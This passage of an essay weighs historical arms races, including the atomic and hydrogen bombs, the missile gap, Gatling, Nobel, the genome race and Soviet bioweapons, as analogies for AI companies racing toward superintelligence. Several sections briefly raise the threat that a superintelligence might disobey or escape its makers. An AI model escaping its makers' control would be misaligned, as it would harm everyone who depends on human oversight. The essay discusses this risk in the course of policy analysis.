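In August 1939 Albert Einstein signed a letter to President Franklin Roosevelt that Szilard had helped write. The *Einstein-Szilard Letter* (1939) warned that Germany had stopped selling uranium from the Czech mines it had seized. It asked only for an official to keep in touch with the physicists, a supply of uranium, and money for experiments. Roosevelt set up a committee, which did little for the next few years. A British report of July 1941 concluded that a bomb was practical, but the chairman of Roosevelt's committee filed it away. Mark Oliphant, an Australian physicist, flew from Britain to find out why nobody had replied, and helped persuade American scientists to push for a much larger programme.

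The United States spent $15 million on the bomb in the three years after Roosevelt received the letter, and more than 100 times as much in the three years after that. At its peak the project employed about 125,000 people. Ord thinks individuals such as Oliphant may have changed the date of the first bomb by a year or more. If he is right, people who start a race are sometimes much harder to replace than they believe.

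In June 1942 Arthur Compton, who ran the American project's Chicago laboratory, warned that Germany might drop atomic bombs in 1943. He had no intelligence about the German project and assumed that its scientists knew whatever he knew. The historian Mark Walker judges that the American and German projects had in fact achieved similar results up to that summer.

But Germany was already giving up on a bomb. Its army had concluded that the research couldn't affect the outcome of the war, and had handed it to a civilian agency. In June 1942 Werner Heisenberg, the leading physicist on the project, told the armaments minister, Albert Speer, and a group of officers that he doubted a bomb was feasible. The Max Planck Society's *German nuclear scientists express doubts about the feasibility of an atomic bomb* dates the end of the German bomb project to that meeting. Speer later recalled hearing that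 production would take at least two years even with full support, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History. Germany continued modest research on reactors. There may have been a real race for about three years, but for the next three only the United States was racing to build a bomb.

### What the Allies learned, and who left

The Allies took more than two years to find this out. British intelligence concluded by the end of 1943 that the German project was making no progress. General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, replied in January 1944 that he couldn't accept this while any evidence contradicted it. In November 1944 Samuel Goudsmit, the chief scientist of a mission that followed Allied troops into Europe, examined captured documents and laboratories. He concluded that Germany had no atomic bomb and wouldn't have one soon. Groves was not fully satisfied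 until the following spring.

Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist at the Los Alamos laboratory, was the only scientist who left the project for reasons of conscience. In the *Rotblat Account*, an extract from an essay he wrote 40 years later, he recalls Groves saying at a dinner in March 1944 that the real purpose of the bomb was to subdue the Soviets. The Soviet Union was then an ally, and thousands of its people were dying every day fighting Germany. When Rotblat learned late that year that the Germans had abandoned their bomb, he asked to leave. Security officers produced a file accusing him of being a spy. He showed that it was false, but they still forbade him to tell his colleagues why he was leaving.

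Rotblat asked other scientists why they had stayed. Most often they said they were curious to see whether the bomb would work. Some hoped it would save American lives by ending the war with Japan, and some feared for their careers. He thought most of the others had no moral worries. None of these reasons depended on Germany, which helps to explain why the news about Germany changed so little. An AI researcher who joins a company out of fear of a careless rival may also find other reasons to stay, and should perhaps decide in advance what news would make them leave.

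Better intelligence might have persuaded more of the scientists to stop. Ord also describes a smaller race that nearly began out of ignorance. In 1943 some of the project's leading scientists feared that Germany might poison Allied food with radioactive material, and began working out how to do the same. They dropped the idea once they decided that such an attack was unlikely. This episode is an exception to Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's finding that information about rivals makes a race more dangerous. But Ord also thinks that if Germany had known in 1942 how much the Americans were about to spend, it would very probably have expanded its own project.

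### What the scientists could not decide

Roosevelt decided in 1941 to leave nuclear policy to a small group of senior officials. Vannevar Bush, who organised American science during the war, told the physicists to build the bomb and not to discuss how the country should use it. The Danish physicist Niels Bohr went directly to Roosevelt in 1944 and urged him to tell the Soviet Union about the bomb before using it, in the hope of avoiding an arms race. Ord writes that Roosevelt was persuaded but that Winston Churchill rejected the idea outright. The Allies would have given away less than Churchill supposed, because Soviet spies already had many of the secrets.

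In June 1945, after Germany's surrender, seven scientists in Chicago tried to influence the decision about using the atomic bomb on Japan. In *The Franck Report*, Franck, Hughes and colleagues (1945) proposed demonstrating the bomb to representatives of the United Nations in a desert or on a barren island. They argued that a surprise attack on a city would destroy the trust needed for an agreement on nuclear weapons. Without an agreement, they expected an arms race to begin "not later than the morning after" the first bomb. They thought other countries would need three or four years to overcome the American head start.

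The Franck Report came too late, because the government's Interim Committee had already recommended on 1 June that the United States use the bomb without warning, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *The Franck Report* (2017). The committee then asked four leading physicists, including Fermi and Robert Oppenheimer, the director of Los Alamos, to look for an alternative. In their *Recommendations on the Immediate Use of Nuclear Weapons* (1945), the physicists wrote that they could see "no acceptable alternative to direct military use", and claimed no special competence in political or military questions.

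Szilard made a last attempt in July with *A Petition to the President of the United States* (1945), in which he and 69 colleagues asked Harry Truman not to use the bomb unless Japan had seen detailed peace terms and refused them. They wrote that America's lead brought "the obligation of restraint". The petition never reached Truman, because James Byrnes, his new secretary of state, opposed it. Byrnes had told Szilard that Congress would want to know what it had got for two billion dollars. Groves later dismissed many of the people who signed.

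American aircraft bombed Hiroshima on 6 August and Nagasaki three days later. By the end of the year, about 140,000 people had died from the Hiroshima bomb. Truman may have had little more to do with the decision than the scientists did. Wellerstein (2025), in *The Most Awful Responsibility*, argues that Truman took no part in it. Truman did approve sparing the city of Kyoto, and afterwards wrote in his diary that the target would be "purely military". On 10 August he ordered the army not to drop any more atomic bombs without his permission.

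The scientists clearly lost control of the bomb. They might not have used that control well, since the four physicists on the panel gave the same advice as the officials. But the Chicago group predicted the arms race more accurately than most of the government, and secrecy kept the public from hearing that prediction.

### Four years with a monopoly

The American government tried to use its lead to prevent an arms race. In March 1946 *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report*, which Oppenheimer helped to write, proposed an international agency that would own the world's uranium mines and run every dangerous nuclear plant. The report accepted that the American monopoly "will inevitably disappear". That June the financier Bernard Baruch presented a version of the plan to the United Nations. His version added punishments for countries that broke the rules, and no country could veto them.

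The two sides disagreed about who should give something up first. Under the Baruch Plan, the United States would keep its bombs until the controls were working, so the Soviets would have had to open their country to inspectors and stop their own project while the Americans still had a monopoly. The Soviet Union wanted the bombs destroyed before any controls began, which would have required the Americans to give up their advantage and trust Joseph Stalin to accept inspections later. In December 1946 ten countries on the UN's atomic energy commission voted for the plan, but it could not work without the agreement of the Soviet Union, which abstained along with Poland.

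Zaidi and Dafoe (2021) find in *Lessons from the Baruch Plan for Nuclear Weapons* that a dangerous technology can create broad support for radical international control, but that the support can be "tenuous and cynical". That description fits both the US and Soviet governments in 1946. A country that is behind is always likely to see a proposal from the leading country as a trick. When Dario Amodei called for slower AI development in September 2026, Xi Jinping described it as a "Cold War playbook", according to Alberto.

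Soviet spies collected about 10,000 pages on the American and British work. Klaus Fuchs, a German physicist at Los Alamos, gave them a detailed description of the plutonium bomb. Historians often estimate that spying saved the Soviet Union one or two years. After the bombing of Hiroshima, every government also knew that an atomic bomb was possible, so a large programme was no longer a gamble. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb on 29 August 1949, four years and six weeks after the first American test, almost exactly when the Chicago scientists had predicted.

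The monopoly also shows how hard it is to turn a lead into lasting safety. The United States was the only nuclear power for four years, yet it did not stop the Soviet Union from becoming the second. It would probably have had to threaten war to do so, as the philosopher Bertrand Russell suggested at the time. Truman's refusal was humane, and few people now regret it. But Plan C requires the winner to protect the world from whatever the next company builds. A careful AI company would face a choice like Truman's, and it could well refuse to threaten its rivals, as he did.

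### The hydrogen bomb

The Soviet test led at once to a second race, this time for the hydrogen bomb, which gets much of its energy from fusing light atoms and can be hundreds of times as powerful as the bomb that destroyed Hiroshima. In October 1949 the government's scientific advisers met with Oppenheimer as chairman, and all eight who attended opposed rushing to build one. Fermi and his colleague Isidor Rabi called it "an evil thing considered in any light" and proposed that the United States invite other countries to join it in promising not to develop the weapon. They thought instruments abroad would probably detect a test by anyone who broke the promise, and the United States would still have its atomic bombs.

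This was close to the conditional pause that Geoffrey Irving now proposes for AI companies, but Truman never tried it. In January 1950 he met his advisers for about seven minutes, asked whether the Russians could build a hydrogen bomb, and approved developing one when they said yes.

The United States tested its first hydrogen device in November 1952. The Soviet Union tested a bomb that used some fusion in August 1953, and a true hydrogen bomb in November 1955. The American lead was nine months or three years, depending on which Soviet test is counted. Truman had asked the right factual question, and this race was real, since Soviet physicists had been working on a hydrogen bomb before he made his decision. Andrei Sakharov, who helped design the Soviet bomb, later wrote that Stalin would have taken American restraint for a trick or a sign of weakness.

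Sakharov's judgement is the best evidence against the advisers' proposal, though he was a young physicist at the time and could only guess what Stalin would do. The proposal's main strength was that the United States could have tried it at little risk. If the Soviets had refused, the United States would have lost perhaps a few months. Its first hydrogen device weighed about 80 tons, far too much for use as a weapon, and its stock of atomic bombs was growing quickly.

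The advisers had more influence than the scientists of 1945 because the government had asked for their opinion, but it still rejected their advice. Most of those who had opposed the hydrogen bomb continued to advise the government or help with weapons research. The United States never built the even larger bomb that Teller wanted next, so *Reflections on "Making the Atomic Bomb"* (2023) goes too far in taking the hydrogen bomb as a sign that people will build any weapon they can.

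### The missile gap

In the late 1950s American officials came to believe that the Soviet Union was far ahead in intercontinental missiles, which can carry a nuclear bomb to another continent in about half an hour. The Soviets had tested one in August 1957, more than a year before the first fully successful American test, and had launched the first satellite, Sputnik, that October. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, boasted that his factories were turning out missiles "like sausages". With enough of them, he might be able to destroy most American bombers on the ground.

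Daniel Ellsberg, a young analyst at the RAND Corporation, worked 70-hour weeks on how to deter such an attack. He and a colleague turned down RAND's generous pension scheme because they doubted they would live to collect it. In 1961 a secret intelligence report gave the true Soviet total as four, when the United States had about 40. Haydn Belfield, a researcher on catastrophic risks, tells this story in *Are you really in a race?* (2022) and describes a similar mistake about bombers.

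| | What American intelligence estimated | What the Soviet Union had | What the United States had |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long-range bombers, mid-1950s | Hundreds | About 30 of its main new type in 1956 | Over 2,500 bombers of all types after its build-up |
| Intercontinental missiles, 1960–61 | Several hundred | 4 | About 40 |

The missile gap was therefore in America's favour. Ellsberg later wrote that he and his colleagues had "made our country and the world less safe". Belfield thinks the false alarm brought the missile build-up forward by about five years. Secrecy helped the mistake persist, because although the army and navy had doubted the air force's figures, few people could see the evidence. The government also classified the corrected count above top secret and continued its build-up.

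A reader of Belfield's essay objected that he had chosen cases that suited his argument. American officials also made the opposite error, underestimating the Soviet Union when they expected it to take much longer to build its first atomic bomb. Belfield accepted that he hadn't shown which error is more common, and said he meant the stories as a caution. They work well as one, because they show that a government frightened of a rival may be wrong by a factor of a hundred. Such a government should spend heavily on better information before it funds a race.

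### Whether the builders were wrong

Critics draw three lessons from this history: a race can be imaginary, builders lose control of their work to governments, and a lead doesn't last long and goes unused. Einstein came to share part of this criticism. According to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Virtual Tour*, he said he would "have never lifted a finger" if he had known that Germany would fail to build a bomb.

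But Einstein didn't know, and given the evidence in 1939, doing nothing would have been reckless. German scientists had discovered fission, Germany had some of the world's best physicists, and it was about to start a war. Otto Frisch, a refugee who helped start the British project, later explained that the idea was fairly obvious and that some German scientists had very probably had it too. Ord finds the decision to race reasonable, and Belfield agrees that it was arguably right at the time. The criticism is much stronger for the end of 1944, when the original reason for building the bomb had gone and only one scientist left the project.

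Defenders can also say that an Allied bomb was far better than a German one. This is surely true, and it is the strongest historical argument for a democratic lead in AI. The United States had a nuclear monopoly for four years and did not use it to conquer anyone. Hitler's Germany would have behaved very differently. The comparison matters less if Germany was never going to build a bomb, but nobody could be sure of that until late in the war.

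Nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, but this is weaker support. President John F. Kennedy put the chance of war during the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 at between one in three and even. If he was right, we avoided war through luck as well as care, and surviving a risk that high doesn't prove the policy was safe.

Estimates of how much the Manhattan Project sped up the atomic bomb are guesses. Belfield suggests as much as a decade, because a peacetime Congress might not have funded a bomb and the Soviet Union would have had nothing to copy. The first bomb might then have appeared after Stalin's death in March 1953, when an agreement would have been easier. *Reflections on making the atomic bomb* puts the delay at only several years, after which several countries would probably have built bombs at about the same time. That could have led to a fairer negotiation or a more frightening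 race. But if the bomb had been built in peacetime, nobody would have had such a strong reason to drop it on a city.

### How far AI resembles the bomb

Ord warns against treating the bomb's history as a guide to AI. The great powers are not in a total war, and AI is a product that companies sell as well as a possible weapon. People are therefore less likely to believe in an AI race that doesn't exist, since anyone can try a rival's latest public model, which Americans could not do with a German reactor. But someone deciding whether to hurry most needs to know about a rival's unreleased models and whether the rival wants superintelligence at all, and people can still be badly wrong about either.

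The founders of AI companies have more freedom than the physicists had. Szilard worked for the army under wartime secrecy and couldn't stop the project or appeal to the public, whereas Amodei can publish essays and delay his next model. Governments can still overrule a company, and export controls forced Anthropic to suspend two models. When Amodei and his rivals asked for a slowdown and Trump refused, Alberto likened the dispute to "Oppenheimer vs Truman". The comparison is only partly right, because Truman already had the bombs, while the companies can still decide what to train and have most of their influence before a dangerous model exists.

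A lead in AI could disappear much faster than a lead in nuclear weapons. Fuchs handed over the design of the plutonium bomb in 1945, but the Soviet Union still needed almost four years to find uranium and build reactors and factories. Scientific work took only about 8 percent of the Manhattan Project's budget, and most of the rest went on building and running plants. AI also needs expensive factories and data centres, but mainly for training. A thief who copies a finished model gets the product itself, and can run it on far fewer chips than its owner used to train it.

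Based on the spying at Los Alamos, Ord expects important ideas to leak within two months to two years even with security as tight as it was there, leaving a leader almost no time to stop and work on safety. He therefore thinks safety research has to proceed alongside capabilities research. This is a serious objection to any plan that saves most of the safety work for the end, though a weaker one if a company can use its most advanced models to do years of safety research in a few months, as Scott Alexander hopes.

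The Cold War also offers a more hopeful comparison. The Financial Express points out that the superpowers eventually eased their race through binding limits on both sides. From the 1970s they agreed to limit their numbers of missiles, which satellites could count. But they agreed only after decades of danger, when each had already built thousands of weapons. If superintelligence is as dangerous as many researchers fear, a similar agreement would have to come before anyone built it.

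The greatest difference is that an atomic bomb doesn't choose its target, so its builders worried about who would own it. The builders of superintelligence also have to worry about whether it will obey its owner. The Manhattan Project faced a similar worry only once, in the summer of 1942, when Teller noticed that the heat of an explosion might set off a reaction in the air or the sea that would spread around the world. Compton later recalled thinking it would be better "to accept the slavery of the Nazis" than to risk ending mankind.

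Further calculations soon convinced the physicists that the atmosphere was safe, and they went on. They were right, but they checked their work in secret, without outside review, and they strongly wanted to continue. In 1954 Los Alamos tested a hydrogen bomb that its scientists expected to release the energy of five million tons of TNT. It released three times as much, because they had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium in it would not react. They had spent much longer on that calculation than on the one about the atmosphere. No AI company can calculate, even that reliably, whether a superintelligence would do as its makers intended.

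## Other precedents for joining in order to control

People on both sides of the argument over AI have looked for precedents other than the atomic bomb. The oldest come from the arms trade, where inventors have long claimed that a deadlier weapon would save lives.

### Gatling and Nobel

Richard Gatling patented his hand-cranked machine gun in November 1862, during the American Civil War. He later explained why in a letter quoted in American Heritage's *Doctor Gatling And His Gun*. He had watched troops leave Indianapolis and come back wounded, sick or dead, and most of the deaths were from disease and exposure. He reasoned that if a gun let one man "do as much battle duty as a hundred", armies could be much smaller and fewer soldiers would fall ill.

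Gatling was right about disease, which killed about twice as many soldiers in that war as combat did. But he wrongly assumed that generals with more powerful soldiers would want fewer of them. An army with machine guns can manage with fewer men if its enemy has no machine guns. In 1879, according to American Heritage, a single Gatling gun killed 473 Zulus in a few minutes. But once both sides have machine guns, each still wants more soldiers than the other. The countries that fought the First World War mobilised more than 60 million men. Machine guns made attacks on trenches very deadly, but artillery probably caused more than half of the casualties, so the estimate repeated in American Heritage that machine guns caused 92 percent is much too high.

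Gatling may not have been sincere. HistoryNet dates his letter to 1877, when he had guns to sell. That August, after a railway strike had led to riots, his company suggested that the president of the Baltimore and Ohio Railroad arm himself before another strike. The company promised that one gun could "clear a street or track, and keep it clear", according to a copy of its letter in Hurry Up Harry's *One Gatling with a full supply of ammunition, can clear a street* (2013). Sincerity would have made little difference, because Gatling had no say over what his customers did.

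Alfred Nobel, the Swedish inventor of dynamite, told his friend Bertha von Suttner, a leading peace campaigner, that his factories might end war sooner than her congresses. He put his hopes in deterrence, thinking that civilised nations would disband their troops once two armies could destroy each other in a second. The Nobel Peace Center's *The Woman Behind the Nobel Peace Prize* attributes this to a letter, which the writer Evan Andrews dates to 1890, but *Peace Perfect Peace* says he told her this in Zurich. Von Suttner died in June 1914, a few weeks before the First World War began.

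The explosives of 1914 couldn't destroy an army in a second, so the war didn't really test Nobel's prediction. Nuclear weapons came much closer to that power. The Diplomat's *Alfred Nobel, Technology, and the End of War* (2021) says few people still believe that deadlier weapons will make war unthinkable, but nuclear deterrence relies on a version of that idea. It may be one reason why the great powers haven't fought an all-out war since 1945, though none of them has disbanded its army. Nobel also tried to promote peace through his will, which Peter Nobel (2001) quotes in *Alfred Bernhard Nobel and the Peace Prize*. The will founded a prize for people who reduced standing armies or promoted peace congresses.

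An AI company has more control over its models than Gatling had over his guns, because it can keep its best model on its own computers and refuse to serve a customer. But both inventors expected other people to respond to a new weapon the way they hoped, and a careful AI company could make the same mistake about its rivals.

### The German Communists

In the early 1930s the German Communist Party expected a Nazi government to collapse quickly and clear the way for a revolution. People often sum up this view with the slogan "After Hitler, our turn" and credit it to the party's leader, Ernst Thälmann, usually without naming a speech or a date. The best-documented version comes from Hermann Remmele, another party leader. In October 1931 he told the German parliament that Communists weren't afraid of the Nazis, who would ruin themselves faster than any other government. The slogan may be a later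 summary of speeches like his.

This belief made the Nazis seem a less urgent threat than they were. The Communists called the Social Democrats, the other large party of the left, "social fascists" and refused to ally with their leaders. In the election of November 1932, the two parties together won 221 seats and the Nazis won 196. Hitler became chancellor in January, and within weeks the police were arresting thousands of Communists. That April the Communist International, which directed the German Communist Party from Moscow, still declared that the dictatorship was speeding up Germany's progress towards revolution. The Nazis held Thälmann for 11 years and then shot him. Remmele fled to Moscow, where Stalin's police executed him.

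Communists eventually governed East Germany, but only because the Soviet army had conquered it in a war that killed tens of millions. The Communists had assumed they could still act after their enemy won. This is a strong warning against the older kind of accelerationism, which welcomes misery because it might bring a revolution sooner, but it is less clearly a warning against building AI first. Scott Alexander could fairly cite it as a case where people who disliked both of their rivals did too little to keep the worse one from winning.

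### Lenin's advice to the same party

In 2026 the programmer Daniel Colascione compared Alexander's essay against SURA with a 1920 pamphlet by Vladimir Lenin, written partly to criticize the left wing of German communism. Alexander and Lenin both argue that people should not leave a compromised institution to stay morally pure.

The German left wanted Communists to quit the trade unions, whose leaders they considered traitors, and start a new union for people who accepted Soviet rule. Lenin, in *"Left-Wing" Communism*, called this "ridiculous and childish nonsense". Ordinary workers were in the existing unions, and more were joining. British membership had risen from 5.5 million at the end of 1917 to about 7.5 million two years later. If Communists left, the workers would hear only from the leaders the Communists despised, who would be delighted to see them go. Lenin added that when Zubatov,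 a police agent under the tsar, set up workers' societies to trap revolutionaries, the Bolsheviks sent members into them and won over some of the workers.

Alexander likewise fears that if worried employees quit, they will leave AI companies to the people who care least. Both writers think their opponents care too much about purity and too little about results.

The comparison fails because people act differently once they are inside. Bolsheviks who joined Zubatov's societies worked against the institution's purpose instead of helping him trap revolutionaries, and Lenin wanted Communists to stay in the unions until they had driven the leaders out. An engineer who joins an AI company to make it more careful usually also helps it build stronger models. The closest match to Lenin's advice would be an employee who organises colleagues to demand a slowdown. Alignment researchers fall in between,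 since their work can make a model both safer and easier to sell.

Lenin also permitted "stratagems, artifices and illegal methods", whereas Alexander doesn't ask anyone to deceive their employer. Alexander's first choice is a treaty, while Lenin had no interest in a settlement with the union leaders.

Another part of the pamphlet resembles Plan C more closely. Lenin wrote that the art of politics lay in judging when a vanguard could take power, and that the vanguard should then keep it while educating everyone else. He conceded that his own government looked like an "oligarchy", because a committee of 19 people guided every important decision. Plan C also relies on a small group to judge the right moment and then use enormous power well. The Bolsheviks never gave up their power, which is a good reason to ask what would make an AI company give up its own, though it doesn't prove that the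 company would behave in the same way.

Lenin's advice was probably sound for unions. From 1929 the German Communists ignored it and organised their own unions, which attracted a few hundred thousand members while the main federation had several million. When the party called a general strike against Hitler on the day he became chancellor, hardly anyone joined. Mass unemployment would have made any strike difficult, but the Communists had also cut themselves off from many of the workers they needed.

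### The race to read the human genome

The public Human Genome Project is the best example of a group that sped up to keep a rival from controlling access to a resource, and succeeded. The project began in 1990, mostly with government money, and planned to read the three billion letters of human DNA by 2005. In May 1998 the biologist Craig Venter announced that he would lead a new company, later called Celera, to do this in three years at about a tenth of the cost. Celera intended to sell access to its data and patent some of the genes, whereas the public laboratories had agreed in 1996 to put their data online within a day of producing it.

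Within days of Venter's announcement, the Wellcome Trust, a British charity, roughly doubled its funding for the project's main British laboratory. The project brought forward its target for a rough draft, first to 2001 and then to the spring of 2000. It had to assemble hundreds of thousands of fragments in the right order. Jim Kent, a graduate student in California who feared that companies would use patents to restrict access to the genome, wrote a program to do this in about a month. He finished the assembly on 22 June 2000, three days before Celera finished its own. President Bill Clinton announced a tie, and the public draft went online in July.

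For up to two years, some genes were available only from Celera because the public project hadn't sequenced them yet. The economist Heidi Williams later estimated that these genes led to 20 to 30 percent less subsequent research and product development than comparable genes that had always been public. If the public project had given up, Celera would have controlled far more genes for longer.

The project succeeded mainly because it only had to publish. Once a sequence was online, anyone could use it whatever Celera did, so the public laboratories didn't need to finish far ahead or persuade Venter of anything. Hurrying also did little harm, because scientists filled nearly all of the draft's 150,000 or so gaps over the next three years.

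Some of what AI companies do is similar. When Anthropic used Claude Mythos to find flaws in widely used software, each repair protected people no matter what attackers did next. But a careful company's superintelligence would not automatically protect anyone from a rival's, and its makers might not get three years to correct a mistake. The public laboratories also didn't have to sell anything, so they could give away what they had raced to produce.

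### A ban that one side broke

In the case of biological weapons, one side stopped and the other continued. In November 1969 President Richard Nixon announced that the United States would give up biological weapons and destroy its stocks. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union signed a treaty banning them, with no provision for routine inspections. The Soviet Union then greatly expanded its programme, much of it inside a pharmaceutical organisation called Biopreparat. Tens of thousands of people eventually worked on diseases such as anthrax, plague and smallpox. Ken Alibek, who helped to run Biopreparat before he moved to the United States in 1992, recalled that he and his colleagues had assumed the Americans were cheating too.

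The Soviet Union continued its biological weapons programme after the United States stopped, as supporters of building first would predict. The best reply is that the United States lost very little by stopping. Nixon told his speechwriter William Safire, "If somebody uses germs on us, we'll nuke 'em." American anthrax couldn't have protected anyone from Soviet smallpox, but vaccines might have, and the treaty allowed vaccine research. The Soviet programme's known victims were mostly Soviet citizens, including more than 60 people killed in 1979 when anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk.

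This reply works for AI only if a country that stops has something else to protect it. Nuclear weapons could deter Soviet leaders from starting an epidemic, but they might not deter a superintelligence that had escaped its makers. If the Soviet laboratories had been working on a germ that could kill everyone, building the same germ wouldn't have made the United States any safer unless the work had also led to a cure.

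The case also shows why a conditional pause like Geoffrey Irving's needs inspections. Western governments didn't learn how large the Soviet programme was until a senior scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected in 1989, 17 years after the treaty.

### Alexander's analogies and Pace's replies

In December 2026 Alexander and Ben Pace argued about joining the AI race almost entirely through analogies. Besides the war in Ukraine and nuclear disarmament, Alexander used the examples of American political parties and Twitter. He thinks both major parties lie constantly, but he supports the Democrats as the lesser evil and wouldn't ask their candidates to drop out and let the Republicans win. He hates Twitter but stays on it because if good people left, bad people would dominate the public square. In the reply that Pace quotes, he admits that none of these analogies is perfect, but he finds them more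 useful than repeatedly asking why people who oppose the doom machine are building it.

Pace used similar settings, but in his the better side builds the dangerous thing itself. In one, the smoke from more than 100 nuclear explosions would kill all the world's crops and everyone with them. Badistan is secretly building enough bombs to threaten this, so Thirdistan starts building them too, planning to make the threat first, seize power and disarm Badistan. In another, a social network is so addictive that its users are dying. A competitor builds one that is just as deadly and plans to fix it once everybody has joined. In Pace's last example, an AI safety company decides to build a doomsday device because its people are more upstanding and "slightly smarter about safety" than its rival's, and he asks whether an employee should stay.

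Alexander and Pace disagree about whether the better side protects people from the danger or adds to it. Ukraine's army protects Ukrainians from Russia's, whereas Thirdistan's bombs protect nobody because they would end the world as surely as Badistan's. Alexander assumes that a careful company's superintelligence would be much less likely to kill everyone than a careless company's. Pace's use of "slightly" implies that the difference would be small.

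Whether quitting is worthwhile depends heavily on how much safer the careful company would be. Neither set of analogies provides evidence about that, so Alexander and Pace could agree completely about Ukraine and Thirdistan and still disagree about AI.

Some of Alexander's comparisons also fit poorly in other ways. An election happens on a fixed date even if a candidate drops out, whereas a leading AI company that stops might delay superintelligence. Voters can also reverse a bad result a few years later, but nobody could reverse human extinction. In the disarmament analogy, a country gives up weapons it already has, while a company that stops training can keep its existing models. Irving's pause is closer to a ceasefire, since a side that stops firing can start again if the other doesn't stop. People can favour offering a ceasefire in a just war without wanting the better side to surrender.

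### What analogies can prove

Analogies are useful for testing a general rule. If the rule that condemns careful AI companies also required Ukraine to surrender, most people would reject or narrow it. Supporters of stopping can limit the rule to things that might kill everyone, so that Ukraine is no longer a counterexample. A historical case can also refute a claim that something always happens. The genome race refutes the claim that speeding up to stop a rival always ends badly, and Biopreparat refutes the claim that rivals always follow a good example.

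Historical cases are much worse at showing how likely a careful AI company is to succeed, partly because writers choose the ones that suit them. A writer who thinks restraint is naive can cite Ukraine, which gave up the Soviet nuclear warheads on its territory in the 1990s and which Russia later invaded. An admirer of restraint can instead cite South Africa, which dismantled its six bombs around 1990 and was not attacked. People also remember disasters better than the uneventful years after one was prevented. Whether a case counts as a success can also depend on which goal the writer judges it by. The Manhattan Project met the goal of having the bomb before Germany, but not the goal of making the world safe from nuclear weapons.

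There are also very few cases. Suppose a careful group got what it wanted in one of five comparable races. Even if those five were a random sample, which they never are, the true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from under 1 percent to about 72 percent.

With so few cases, it is easy to find a false explanation for the one that succeeded. A feature that has nothing to do with success, and is as likely to be present as absent in each case, has a 1 in 16 chance of perfectly separating the one success from the four failures. Someone who checked 32 such features could expect to find two that seemed to explain the difference.

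A feature is a more convincing explanation if we can see how it produced the result. The genome project could reach its goal by its own actions, and other people could correct its mistakes afterwards. Gatling needed generals to send soldiers home, Nobel needed governments to disband their armies, and the German Communists needed the Nazis to fail quickly, but none of them could make this happen. A careful AI company is in the genome project's position when it repairs software or publishes a safety method, but closer to Gatling's when it needs its rivals to follow its good example and slow down.
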